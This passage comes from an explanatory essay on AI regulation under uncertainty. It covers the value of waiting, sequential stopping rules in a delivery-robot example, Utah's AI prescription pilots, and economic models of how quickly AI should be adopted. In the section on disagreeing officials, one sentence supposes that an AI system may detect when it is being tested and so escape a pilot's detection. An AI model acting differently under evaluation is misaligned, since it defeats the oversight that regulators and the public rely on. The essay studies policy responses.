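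Waiting ten years saves $1.33 billion on average, because it postpones the policy's cost and half the time avoids it altogether. The extra pollution costs $1.24 billion. Waiting is therefore better by less than $90 million, and small changes in the assumptions reverse the result. If 1 per cent of the pollution breaks down each year instead of 2 per cent, the damage lasts longer and acting now is better by about $160 million. Acting now is also better, by about $100 million, if the rate stays at 2 per cent but the government can recover 90 per cent of the policy's cost by repealing it in year ten.

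More uncertainty made waiting more attractive. When Pindyck changed the possible damage from $10 or $30 to zero or $40, waiting was better by $506 million. The average damage was the same, but the policy might now turn out to be unnecessary. The whole benefit of waiting comes from avoiding an unnecessary policy, since the government would adopt it anyway if the damage were $40.

This result applies only when people become less sure about a danger without expecting it to be any worse on average. If they discover that an AI system might cause a catastrophe they had not considered, the expected harm also goes up, which is a reason to act sooner.

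### Should legislators hold off on AI bills?

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, uses real options to argue against passing AI bills early. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) argues that it is often best to let a new technology get further ahead of the law, since lawmakers can act later when they know where the problems are. In his view, a rule's immediate benefits are therefore not enough to justify it, because passing it means giving up the chance to write a better one.

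Rinehart also argues that waiting does not leave AI unregulated. He counts more than 500 federal AI-related regulations, standards and other governance documents, in addition to consumer protection law, product recalls and court cases on algorithmic discrimination. An article in Lawfare adds that hasty laws become obstacles that outlast the technology they were written for. The Center for Growth and Opportunity offers some evidence of this, citing an estimate by the consulting firm Deloitte that 67.4 per cent of US regulations had never been updated. But some of those rules may have stayed the same because they worked, so the figure does not measure how many bad rules survive.

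The hospital example can test the argument. In the right-hand column below, the regulator adopts the rule at once, runs the same pilot while it is in force, and repeals it if the pilot gives the all-clear. Repeal recovers 10 of the 20 that the rule costs.

| Harm made unpreventable by delay | Wait for the pilot | Rule now, kept for good | Rule now, repealed after an all-clear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
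| 0 | 18 | 26 | 24.9 |
| 25 | 24 | 26 | 23.4 |
| 40 | 27.6 | 26 | 22.5 |

When delay does no harm, waiting is clearly best. When delay makes 25 units of harm unpreventable, waiting beats a permanent rule but does slightly worse than a rule the regulator can repeal. In that case, waiting and the repealable rule break even if repeal recovers about 46 per cent of the rule's cost. When delay makes 40 units unpreventable, waiting is the worst of the three options. So Rinehart is right when delay does little harm and rules are hard to repeal.

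Many existing AI problems fit the first condition. If a bank's software discriminates against some applicants, they can already sue, and a new law next year would still help most future applicants. An AI system that helps someone release a disease is different, because much of the damage might be done before the first court case. Rinehart argues that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks. The pilot in the example is a method of detection, and it helps only if enough harm can still be prevented when it detects a problem.

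How much repeal can undo depends partly on what a rule requires. If a company must publish a yearly safety report, most of the cost is staff time, and repeal ends it. If a company must abandon a model it has already trained, repeal comes too late to undo the loss. Lawmakers can also write an expiry date into a rule. The Lawfare article recommends limiting the duration of AI laws, but a law that does expire weakens the option-value argument for passing no law. The Center for Growth and Opportunity points out that expiry dates do not always work, since Congress repeatedly extended the Patriot Act, a 2001 anti-terrorism law that was due to expire in 2005.

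The argument also depends on lawmakers learning something while they wait. If the regulator in the example neither regulates nor runs a pilot, its average cost is 30, higher than the rule's. Much of the evidence about AI is inside companies, so waiting alone may teach lawmakers little. *Radical Optionality*, a recent essay on AI policy, recommends avoiding overregulation in the short term while giving the government better information and more power to regulate. Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, presents a similar approach as an alternative both to leaving developers alone and to making them prove that their systems are safe. In the example, better information would make the pilot more accurate, and new powers would let the rule take effect sooner.

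A legislature that waits may not really hold an option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how companies should adopt AI, repeats a warning that postponing a decision creates an option only if there is a credible right to act later, a limit on the possible losses and a real decision still to make. A company that waits to buy software easily meets these conditions, because it can buy next year and loses at most a year's use. A legislature has the legal right to act next year, but by then the industry may be rich enough to block a bill. The possible losses are also much harder to limit, and they fall on people who had no say in the decision to wait.

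### When nobody agrees on the probabilities

All these calculations started from a 30 per cent chance of danger, but for many AI risks nobody has a reliable figure. The OECD notes that waiting can still help, because it may reveal the missing probabilities, but that delay has no benefit if there is no way to learn them.

One way to avoid the problem is to ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example this means adopting the rule, which costs 40 at worst, while the other choices can cost 100 or more. But this method would still lead to the rule if the chance of danger were one in a million.

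A better approach is to calculate the probabilities at which the best decision changes. If the pilot costs 1 and the delay makes harm of 25 unpreventable, never regulating is best when the danger is less than 10 per cent likely. Between 10 and 34 per cent the pilot is best, and above that the regulator should act now. An official who thinks the chance is 15 per cent and one who thinks it is 30 per cent should therefore both choose the pilot.

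Sometimes the disagreement is too wide for that. Suppose one official puts the chance at 8 per cent and another at 50 per cent. Both then work out an average cost for each of the three choices.

| Official's estimate of the danger | Rule now | Pilot, then decide | Never regulate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 per cent | 21.6 | 8.6 | 8 |
| 50 per cent | 30 | 38 | 50 |

Neither official thinks the pilot is the best choice, but both greatly prefer it to what the other wants. They should also both accept a rule if the pilot raises an alarm and no rule if it gives an all-clear. After the delay, the rule is worth having if the danger is more than 36 per cent likely. An alarm would raise the first official's estimate from 8 to 41 per cent, and an all-clear would lower the second's from 50 to 18 per cent.

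This works only if the two officials agree, before the pilot starts, on how often it would miss a dangerous system, though they may never agree on how likely the danger is. Suppose the more worried official thinks the pilot would catch a dangerous system only 30 per cent of the time, perhaps because the system can tell when it is being tested. An all-clear would then lower that official's estimate of the chance of danger only to 44 per cent, and they would still want the rule.

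## How does a stopping rule work?

The pilot in the hospital example produced a single result at the end, either an alarm or an all-clear. Most real pilots produce evidence a little at a time, and someone has to decide after each new piece whether to continue. The standard method is the sequential test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It keeps a running score that rises with evidence of harm and falls with evidence of safety. Before the pilot starts, the regulator sets an upper line, at which it will act, and a lower line, at which it will clear the technology. The regulator also needs to set a deadline, because the score can stay between the lines for a long time.

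### A pilot with delivery robots

Suppose a city is trying out delivery robots. Officials can accept 2 serious incidents per million hours of operation but would want a binding rule if the rate were 4. They will tolerate a 5 per cent chance of being wrong in either case.

If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate r, the chance of seeing n of them in t million hours is (rt)ⁿe⁻ʳᵗ/n!. Dividing the chance at a rate of 4 by the chance at a rate of 2 leaves 2ⁿe⁻²ᵗ. This ratio is how many times more likely the record is if the robots are dangerous. The score is its natural logarithm:

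score = n ln 2 − 2t

Each incident adds about 0.69 to the score, and each million hours subtracts 2. The lines are at +2.94 and −2.94 because 2.94 is the natural logarithm of 0.95/0.05, or 19. At either line, the record is 19 times as likely under one rate as under the other. An official who started with a 30 per cent estimate of danger, as in the hospital example, would raise it to 89 per cent at the upper line or lower it to 2 per cent at the lower one.

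| Million hours so far | Clear the robots if incidents total | Adopt the rule if incidents total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | too early to clear | 8 or more |
| 2 | 1 or fewer | 11 or more |
| 3 | 4 or fewer | 13 or more |
| 4 | 7 or fewer | 16 or more |

If there are no incidents, the pilot clears the robots after about 1.5 million hours, and each incident postpones that by about 350,000 hours. The pilot's average length depends on the true incident rate. At 2 incidents per million hours, the score falls by about 0.61 per million hours on average. It ends at −2.94 in 95 per cent of pilots and +2.94 in the rest, an average of about −2.65, so the pilot takes about 4.3 million hours on average. At 4 incidents per million hours, the score rises by about 0.77 per million hours on average, and the average pilot takes about 3.4 million hours. A pilot of fixed length would need about 8 million hours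 to be as reliable.

The test takes longest when the true incident rate lies between the two rates being compared. At 3 incidents per million hours, the score barely drifts, so the pilot lasts about 6 million hours on average, and around a quarter of such pilots would still be undecided after 8 million. Officials could set a deadline of 8 million hours and agree to adopt the rule if the score is above zero at that point. This deadline raises the error rates slightly but guarantees a decision.

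The example assumes that the robots stay the same. Suppose they log 1 million hours a quarter and the company replaces their software every quarter. Even a version with a perfect record would need 1.5 million hours to be cleared, so no version could be cleared before it was replaced. A dangerous version would set off the alarm before the company retired it only about one time in ten.

Officials could carry the score over from one version to the next, which makes sense if the updates are small. But a good record could then hide a bad update. If earlier versions have brought the score down to −2, it has to rise by almost five points to show that a new version is dangerous, at an average of 0.77 a quarter. Officials could also count events that are more common than serious incidents, such as emergency stops. If these happen 20 times per million hours in safe robots and 40 times in dangerous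 ones, the test needs only a tenth of the hours and can easily be finished within a quarter. This works only if robots that make more emergency stops also cause more serious incidents. Driverless cars, which have rarer accidents, and frontier AI models, which are updated faster, raise the same problem.

### Looking too often

An ordinary significance test is designed to be used once, on finished data. Used that way, it gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when nothing is wrong. If officials instead run it every month on all the data so far and stop when the result looks convincing, a striking result is more likely to arise by chance. If each month adds the same amount of data, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 8 per cent after two tests, 14 per cent after five and 19 per cent after ten. With no limit on the number of tests, a false alarm is certain eventually. A company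 can exploit the same effect by prolonging a pilot until its record happens to look good and then asking for approval.

Wald's lines avoid this problem. Any sequence of events that takes the score to the upper line is at least 19 times as likely at a rate of 4 as at a rate of 2, so the total probability of all such sequences is also at least 19 times as high. That total cannot exceed 100 per cent at a rate of 4, so at a rate of 2 it is at most one nineteenth, or just over 5 per cent, however often officials check the score. This limit no longer holds if they change the two rates or the definition of a serious incident after seeing some of the data.

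Drug trials use a version of this with fewer looks, planned in advance and usually made by an independent committee so that the people running the trial do not learn the results and change how they behave. Each look has a stricter limit than an ordinary test. With five equally spaced looks, for example, a limit of about 1.6 per cent at each keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5 per cent. Other plans require overwhelming evidence at the first look and relax the limit later, so that the final analysis is almost an ordinary test. Thijssen and Bregantini (2017), in *Costly Sequential Experimentation and Project Valuation*, attribute the recent interest in stopping trials early to the rising cost of developing drugs.

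Many trials also have a futility limit, a point at which the organisers stop because success has become very unlikely. Suppose a new drug has to help clearly more patients than the old one, and halfway through it has helped fewer. Continuing would expose more patients to an inferior treatment with almost no chance of changing the conclusion. Stopping cannot get a useless drug approved, though it occasionally means abandoning a good one.

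A pilot can be futile because it is too small. If the delivery company cut its fleet to 200,000 hours a quarter, clearing the robots would take at least 22 months, even with no incidents. A city with a one-year deadline would know from the start that the pilot could not clear them in time, and should enlarge it or decide without it.

### Setting the lines by cost

The 5 per cent limits in the robot example were arbitrary. If missing a danger is much worse than imposing a needless rule, officials might accept a 20 per cent chance of a false alarm but only a 1 per cent chance of a miss. Wald's formulas then put the upper line at 1.60 and the lower line at −4.38. Six incidents in the first million hours, instead of eight, would now be enough for a rule, while robots with no incidents would have to run for 2.2 million hours before officials cleared them.

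Thijssen and Bregantini object that conventional limits in medical research do not reflect what each mistake costs, so they calculate the limits from the costs instead. In their model, a health service watches a trial in which patients enter in pairs, one receiving the new treatment and the other the existing one. Running the trial and switching to the new treatment both cost money. The best policy is to adopt the treatment once the probability that it is better rises above an upper limit, abandon it once that probability falls below a lower one, and continue the trial in between. They illustrate the model with data on robot-assisted and standard prostate surgery.

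Noisier data bring the two lines closer together, because each observation is less informative. In real options analysis, more uncertainty usually widens the gap, but there the uncertainty is about how large the costs and benefits will be. Here the value of the treatment if it works is known, and the noise is only in the measurements. Noisier data do not always lead to a quicker decision, though, because the estimate also moves more slowly towards the lines.

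Late results have a similar effect. If the benefits of a treatment take years to appear, the health service pays for the trial long before it has the results. The gap between the lines shrinks, and in some cases the best policy is to decide at once, whatever the starting estimate. A pilot is therefore a poor way to study harms that develop slowly, such as the effect of an AI companion on a child's friendships over several years, unless researchers can find an early sign that predicts them.

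Uncertainty can even be a reason to act sooner. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous, 2023) models a government that can cut emissions once, at an unrecoverable cost. The damage from each unit of pollution fluctuates randomly around a trend, and the government doesn't know whether that trend is up or down. It watches the damage and acts when it is confident enough that the trend is upward.

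In their calculations, larger random fluctuations made the government wait longer on average, which is the usual value-of-waiting effect. A steeper possible trend, up or down, made it act earlier, partly because a steep trend is easier to see through the noise and partly because of compounding. If a harm of 100 is equally likely to grow by 5 per cent every year or shrink by 5 per cent every year, its average size after 20 years is about 150. At 10 per cent, the average is about 340, so a wider range of trends also means more expected harm. Wider uncertainty favoured waiting in Pindyck's factory example, but there the average damage stayed the same.

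The result comes from numerical examples of one model, so it does not prove that regulators of other technologies should hurry. It does distinguish noisy data from uncertainty about how a harm will develop. Officials have a reason to collect more data before acting if monthly counts of AI-assisted fraud fluctuate widely, but they may have a reason to act earlier if nobody knows whether such fraud will fade or multiply.

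### When the company runs the tests

The explanation so far has assumed that one decision-maker runs the pilot, bears the costs and chooses when to stop. In practice companies usually do the testing, and their interests differ from the public's. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models this situation in two phases. Before launch, the company tests a product until the probability that it is good rises to an approval line or falls to a line at which testing ends. After launch, people continue to learn from ordinary use, and the product leaves the market if the probability falls to a withdrawal line.

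Without any regulation, the company in the model would launch at once and never withdraw, because it earns the same whether or not the product is harmful. Governments can change this by making the company pay for the harm (liability), ordering it to withdraw the product, or requiring approval before launch. Henry and colleagues note that drugs take an average of twelve years from pre-clinical testing to approval in the United States, while the Boeing 737 MAX airliner was tested for less than two years before American authorities certified it. They suggest that aviation relies more on the threat of liability. That threat did not prevent two of the new aircraft from crashing within two years of entering service.

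The best combination of approval and liability depends on how much a good product benefits people other than its maker. If the maker captures all the benefit, making it pay for all the harm gives it the right incentives, and approval is unnecessary. If the benefits to others are modest, the regulator should set the approval and withdrawal thresholds where they would be best for society and add some liability. Without liability, the company tests too much, since it can profit from a bad product that gets a lucky run of results.

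If a product would greatly benefit others, as a vaccine does in a pandemic, the company has too little reason to test it. The regulator should then remove liability and make both lines more lenient, so that the company does not give up on a promising product. Strict approval can therefore reduce how much evidence anyone collects.

Many people expect advanced AI to bring large benefits to people who never pay for it, which in this model would favour lenient approval. But the model also assumes that harm stops when the regulator withdraws the product. A regulator can order a company to switch off a chatbot on its own servers, but nobody can recall an AI model once thousands of people have downloaded its files, so the case for lenient approval is much weaker there. Liability is also limited, because a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

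Henry and colleagues also treat the test results as public. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) considers companies that know more about their models than the regulator does. In its scheme, a company pays a fee to enter the market, and its test results determine how much it may charge. The regulator sets the terms so that a company whose model breaks the rules expects to lose money and stays out, while a compliant company expects a profit. Singh and colleagues prove that this can work perfectly only if every random mixture of failing models would also fail.

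Suppose speech-recognition software must be at least 75 per cent accurate for each of two accents. One model scores 95 and 65, and another scores 65 and 95, so both fail. A company that sends each request to one of the two at random scores 80 on both accents and passes, without improving either model. If the regulator tightens the terms to exclude this mixture, it also excludes an honest company with a single model that scores 80 on both. A requirement for average accuracy across all users would not have this problem, but it would allow a model that serves one group badly. The scheme also assumes that companies know whether they comply and act on what they expect to earn.

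### Utah's AI prescriptions

Utah uses a staged design. In autumn 2026 Nolla Health began offering adults in the state prescriptions for acne creams and gels, chosen by an AI system from a short approved list. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes the stages. In the first, a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second, which runs to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them afterwards. In the third, doctors review only a sample.

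The pilot has to meet conditions on results as well as patient numbers before it can advance. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a pilot of this kind can apply to leave the first stage only if doctors agree with at least 95 per cent of the AI's prescriptions and the system has missed no hard stops. A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy or severe acne, that requires the system to refuse and refer the patient to a doctor. If a patient suffers a serious adverse event, the company has to report it within 24 hours and doctors go back to approving every prescription.

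The office wants these results "across hundreds of cases", but 100 patients could supply that many only if refills or repeat assessments count as cases. The office describes weekly reviews in the second stage and monthly samples of at least 10 per cent in the third, while ASCO AI in Oncology reports daily reviews and weekly samples.

The arithmetic used for the robots also applies to the 95 per cent benchmark. If doctors would agree with a system 90 per cent of the time, it has about a 6 per cent chance of reaching at least 95 agreements in 100 cases. At a true rate of 93 per cent, the chance is 29 per cent. Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96 per cent of its system's recommendations, but a system at exactly 96 per cent would miss the benchmark about one time in five. These chances assume a single check at 100 cases. If a company could keep collecting cases and apply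 whenever its running average passed 95 per cent, weak systems would pass more often, for the same reason that repeated checks produce false alarms.

A high rate of agreement also does little to rule out rare harm. If the system makes a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 patients, there is a 90 per cent chance that none will appear among the first 100 and a 61 per cent chance that none will appear among the first 500. Missing such a mistake matters less for acne creams than it would for heart drugs. The office says it requires more evidence where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo, and it has excluded controlled substances from every prescribing pilot so far.

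In an earlier Utah pilot, a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. The pilot could originally advance, with the office's approval, after 250 prescriptions in total. The office now requires 250 within each group of medicines, so a long record with one kind of drug no longer counts as evidence about another. A third pilot, by Legion Health, combines counts with stricter requirements for results. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, it needs more than 98 per cent agreement on its first 250 renewals, which allows at most four disagreements, and then 99 per cent on the next 1,000.

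In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials refused because doctors were still approving every renewal. They said the system had to show consistent safety in each phase before the next one began, but they didn't specify what results would count as passing. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits yet. With doctors approving every renewal, a clean record mostly shows that the AI and the doctors are safe together. The cases where they disagreed are better evidence about the AI alone, and Doctronic rated all of those between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk".

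All these rules govern the stages inside a pilot. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla's pilot lasts 12 months from its launch, unless the office extends it. The office says the main purpose of its pilots is to find out whether a state rule needs updating, and how. It reports its findings to the legislature every year, but its published answers do not specify any result that would lead it to recommend a permanent rule, so a company could pass every stage without the state having said what it would do next.

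## Does a regulator learn more by holding a technology back or by letting it be used?

A stopping rule settles when a pilot ends, but not how widely people should use the technology in the meantime. That depends on where the evidence comes from. A city can find out how often delivery robots hit pedestrians only by letting robots onto its pavements, which is called learning by doing. But even a city with no robots can wait for court cases elsewhere to finish and see whether robot companies have to pay for injuries, which is called learning by waiting. Economists have modelled each kind separately and, in 2026, both together.

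### Learning from quiet years

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model learning by waiting. Their new technology improves faster than the old one, but it may turn out to cause a disaster, a word they use broadly enough to cover AI-aided cyberattacks and mass unemployment. If the technology is the dangerous kind, the disaster arrives at random at a rate of λ a year. Every year without one is mildly reassuring, so the probability μ that a disaster is coming falls at the rate

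μ̇ = −λμ(1 − μ)

Suppose μ, the probability that a technology is dangerous, starts at 0.2, and λ, the yearly rate at which a dangerous technology causes a disaster, is 0.1. A dangerous technology then takes ten years on average to cause a disaster. After ten years without one, μ is still 0.084. Even a dangerous technology has a 36.8 per cent chance of causing no disaster in that time, so a decade without one is common whether or not the technology is dangerous.

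If the disaster happens, every sector of the economy that uses the technology wants to go back to the old one, but each has a probability η of being stuck. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is schools, which may be unable to get rid of chatbots even after learning that they harm students. Leaving out a term for how well the technology suits each sector, a sector should adopt it when

Qₙ − Qₒ > μλη [ Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − 1)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ) ]

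The left side is this year's extra output, where Qₙ is the new technology's output and Qₒ is the old one's. On the right, μλ is the chance of a disaster this year, and the square brackets contain the lifetime loss of a stuck sector. That sector loses the old technology's output and suffers yearly damage equal to δ times the new technology's output, minus that output. The two technologies grow at rates gₙ and gₒ, and ρ is the rate at which future amounts lose value.

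In the published example, the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, ρ is 4 per cent, half the sectors would be stuck, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. A dangerous technology takes 20 years on average to cause a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman set the starting probability at 20 per cent, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they wanted to include lesser harms.

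Suppose the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year. By the thirtieth quiet year, it is 20 per cent more productive than the old one, and μ has fallen to about 5 per cent. A sector that would suffer damage of twice its output gains 0.20 a year by adopting and expects to lose 0.18, so it should adopt. A sector that would suffer damage of three times its output expects to lose 0.29, so it should wait. As μ falls and the technology improves, adopting becomes worthwhile for more sectors each year. Adoption also speeds up, because the damage a sector can risk roughly doubles each time μ halves.

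The table applies the condition to both growth rates in the example.

| Years without a disaster | Sectors that should have adopted, if the technology improves 2.6% a year | If it improves 3.8% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | none | under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | all | 58% |

Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 per cent. The faster-improving technology should spread more slowly, except in the early years, because the damage grows along with its abilities. For a sector where the damage is three times output, the extra loss from being stuck with the technology starts at 2 a year. Over all future years, this adds up to about 143 at the lower rate and 1,000 at the higher one. Faster growth also makes the distant future a larger share of the total benefit, so a few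 years' delay matters less.

The result depends on damage growing with ability. In Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024), where each sector's damage stays constant, faster improvement calls for faster adoption. They argue that most of the AI harms people fear grow with ability, since a better language model writes better disinformation. That is plausible for disinformation and hacking, but less so for harms like cheating on homework, which an average model already makes easy.

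The result also depends on stuck sectors staying stuck for ever. At 3.8 per cent growth, half of the loss of 1,000 falls more than 340 years in the future. If every stuck sector could escape within 50 years, with the other numbers unchanged, the faster-improving technology should spread sooner. The delays are also long partly because the example starts with two equally productive technologies, so there is nothing to gain at first from switching. If the new one began 50 per cent ahead, about 12 per cent of sectors should adopt it at once at the lower growth rate. The case for going gradually depends less on these assumptions than the figure of 40 to 60 years does.

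Companies left alone adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. For example, social media platforms could be among the first to adopt because AI disinformation is profitable for them, even though its harm to democracy means they should be among the last. A uniform tax slows adoption but cannot change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a regulator can improve on doing nothing by letting low-damage sectors use the technology freely and barring the others until a set date. To do this, the regulator needs a rough idea of which uses are most dangerous. The European Union's AI Act already sorts uses in a similar way.

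### When harm shows up only in use

In the 2.6 per cent example, no sector should use the technology for the first 18 years, yet people grow steadily more confident in it during that time. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence arrives at the same speed however many sectors have adopted the technology, arguing that people can recognise many misuses before it is widespread. That could be true if other countries were using it or laboratories could find the dangers.

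*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024, published in Economic Policy in 2025) assumes the opposite. In its model, a government chooses how much of the economy uses AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy using it. The government therefore finds out for certain whether AI is harmful if the whole economy uses it, and learns nothing if no one does.

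Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if harmful, damage of 4, and that the second period counts for 90 per cent as much as the first. Without any learning, AI is worth using if it is less than 25 per cent likely to be harmful. Now suppose the likelihood is 30 per cent, but the government can learn from use and withdraw the technology afterwards. Universal use loses 0.2 on average in the first period. There is a 70 per cent chance that AI proves safe and brings a benefit of 1 in the second, which is worth 0.63 today. So the government should accept the early loss, and it should do so at any likelihood up to 39 per cent. (The general cutoff is (1 + D)b/(d + Db), where b is the benefit, d the damage and D the weight on the second period. The 2024 manuscript misprints the plus sign in the denominator as a minus.)

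The advice is more cautious if nobody can withdraw AI after adopting it. The next table shows how much of the economy should ideally use AI in the first period under four sets of assumptions. In the last column, research has a 50 per cent chance of exposing a harm in the first period even if nobody uses AI.

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible | Learning by waiting, irreversible |
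| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | all | all | all | all |
| 20% | all | all | 69% | none yet |
| 28% | none | all | 42% | none yet |
| 35% | none | all | none | none yet |
| 45% | none | none | none | none |

In the row for 20 per cent, a government that expects AI to be worthwhile should still hold off completely if it will learn something by waiting and cannot reverse adoption. If it can learn only from use, it should let about two-thirds of the economy adopt AI. In the row for 28 per cent, a government that expects AI to do more harm than good should still allow some use, because it might learn that AI is safe.

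These results assume that doubling the number of users doubles the chance of spotting a harm, which is seldom true. If a fault affects one user in 1,000, it is almost certain to appear among the first 10,000 users, and adding ten million more would only increase the damage. A fault that affects one user in ten million takes millions of users to find. A trial can therefore be smaller when the feared harm is more common. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), an article for general readers, Gans also recommends small-scale experiments over a pause in development, so that harms are found while people can still limit them.

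Laboratory tests can replace real-world use when a technology behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as drugs and building materials do. They are less reliable when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. Gans gives the example of AI in education, where a short test might find only that AI makes assessment harder and students less motivated, and miss the personalised teaching that develops over several years. A short test can also miss harms, as when a social media algorithm looks harmless at first but changes how people behave once everyone uses it.

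Governments also have some influence over how reversible a technology is. Gans points out that regulators can steer people away from a harmful design only if a workable alternative exists, and that nuclear power developed from designs chosen for military reasons, which may not have been the safest. Funding research on other designs makes it easier to switch later.

### When the company knows more

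In both of those models, companies and the government know the same things about the danger. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) considers a company that learns privately as it develops a technology, and a regulator that does not know what the company will learn or how fast. The company also wants to develop the technology further than society would want, for instance because it bears only part of the harm.

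Suppose the next step in development would bring a benefit of 10 if the technology is safe and cause harm of 100 if it is not, and the company would bear only 10 of that harm. Stopping is better for society if the chance of danger is above about 9 per cent, but the company will continue unless it thinks the chance is above 50 per cent. If private tests lower the company's estimate from 60 to 40 per cent, it will continue in good faith even though stopping would still be better for society. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this "weak optimism". In their model, the resulting harm to society can grow without limit if nothing stops the company.

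They look for the policy that does best in the worst case across everything the company might learn. The answer is a fixed fee for taking part, no further tax on development up to a cap, and a ban on going beyond it. Below the cap, a company that wants to stop after bad news is always right to stop, because it is more willing to take risks than society is. A tax that rose with each step could make it stop to avoid the tax rather than because of bad news. At the cap, the company has to stop however hopeful it is, because the regulator cannot tell whether its hope is well founded.

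If the regulator is learning too, the best cap changes with the regulator's own estimate of the danger, and private assurances from the company should not affect it. A company with good evidence can still let the regulator check that evidence. The regulator would need to see all the tests, because a company would be more willing to share good results than bad ones.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles similarly find that a tax equal to the expected harm does not produce the best outcome when developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what they believe. Under their policy, an algorithm is either released at once or tested in a sandbox, then released or withdrawn depending on the results. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), Gans finds that holding companies liable for harm often works better than restricting them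 in advance. Koh and Sanguanmoo reply that limited liability leaves part of the problem in place, citing the 2008 financial crisis, in which firms took risks whose full cost they would not bear.

### A speed limit for technology

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) add learning by waiting, so evidence comes from the passage of time as well as from scaling the technology up. Their resulting policy is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a company may scale up in each period, which the regulator resets as evidence comes in.

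The regulator sets the limit at the pace it would choose for scaling the technology if it were in charge and had only its own evidence. For an AI system that gives medical advice, the limit might be 10,000 users in the first year and 100,000 in the second, or still 10,000 if hospitals report a pattern of bad advice. A company that privately discovers a problem may stop at 2,000 without a penalty, but one that is privately sure of its product still has to wait.

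Their first theorem is that no other policy guarantees society a better result, whatever extra information the company has and however much more risk it likes to take. The regulator can guarantee no more than it could achieve by running the technology itself, because the company might know nothing extra. The speed limit achieves that much even if the company is reckless, since the company then follows the limit. If the company goes slower, it does so because it has learned something or wants to keep its options open, and society gains from that too.

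A regulator might announce a policy and later find that a different one has become better, and a company that expects this can manipulate the regulator. The second theorem shows that, among the policies with the best guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator never has a reason to abandon. The theorem requires the technology to have a finite number of possible levels.

Both theorems rest on other strong assumptions. They assume that the regulator can see the level of the technology and enforce the cap, that the company knows at least as much as the regulator, and that the technology is either good or bad, with scaling making a good one better and a bad one worse. They also assume that scaling is irreversible, so the regulator can hold the limit where it is but never lower it. A regulator that could shrink a fleet of robots or cut a chatbot's user numbers would want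 to use that power as well, and could let the technology grow faster at first.

Speed limits can also allow time for safety research and new laws. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold when a bad technology can become a good one over time, provided this is no easier at a larger scale. They don't argue that governments should slow AI down now. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling has taught people a great deal. The lack of harm is the weaker reason, because in Acemoglu and Lensman's example, three years without a disaster would lower the probability of one only from 20 to 18 per cent.

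### Which technologies fit which model

The models disagree mainly because they start from different assumptions.

| Model | Source of evidence | Can people stop using the technology? | Who has the evidence? | Best policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Time | Not in every sector | Everyone | Slow spread, least dangerous uses first |
| Gans | Use | Both cases | Everyone | Fast spread if people can stop, partial use if they can't |
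| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Time and use | No | The company knows at least as much as the regulator | A cap that moves with the regulator's evidence |

Delivery robots and driverless cars are close to Gans's reversible case. Many of their failures appear only on real streets, and a city can order the vehicles off the road the same day. But the regulator needs access to the company's records to learn from the use it permits.

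Chatbots in schools are a harder case. Gans uses them as an example, as do Acemoglu and Lensman, and they suggest that the effects appear only in real classrooms and that schools may struggle to go back. That matches the irreversible column for learning by doing, where partial use is often best. If some schools adopt chatbots and others keep their old methods, researchers can compare the two, and the old methods are still there if the chatbots turn out badly.

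If regulators allow the use of AI that might help somebody make a biological weapon, they could end up learning about its risks from an attack. Supervised tests can provide some evidence without public use, so Acemoglu and Lensman's advice to wait fits this case better than learning by doing. Their formula also implies that regulators should infer little from years without an attack.

A company can sometimes choose whether a release is reversible, by keeping a model on its own servers or letting people download the files. A staged rollout can therefore put the reversible steps first, starting with supervised testers, then widening access through the company's servers, and releasing downloadable files last. The regulator then does most of its learning while mistakes are still easy to correct. The theory supports this kind of staged rollout best. It gives much less support to stages that advance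 by date alone, unless the passage of time brings evidence.

### What should the speed limit measure?

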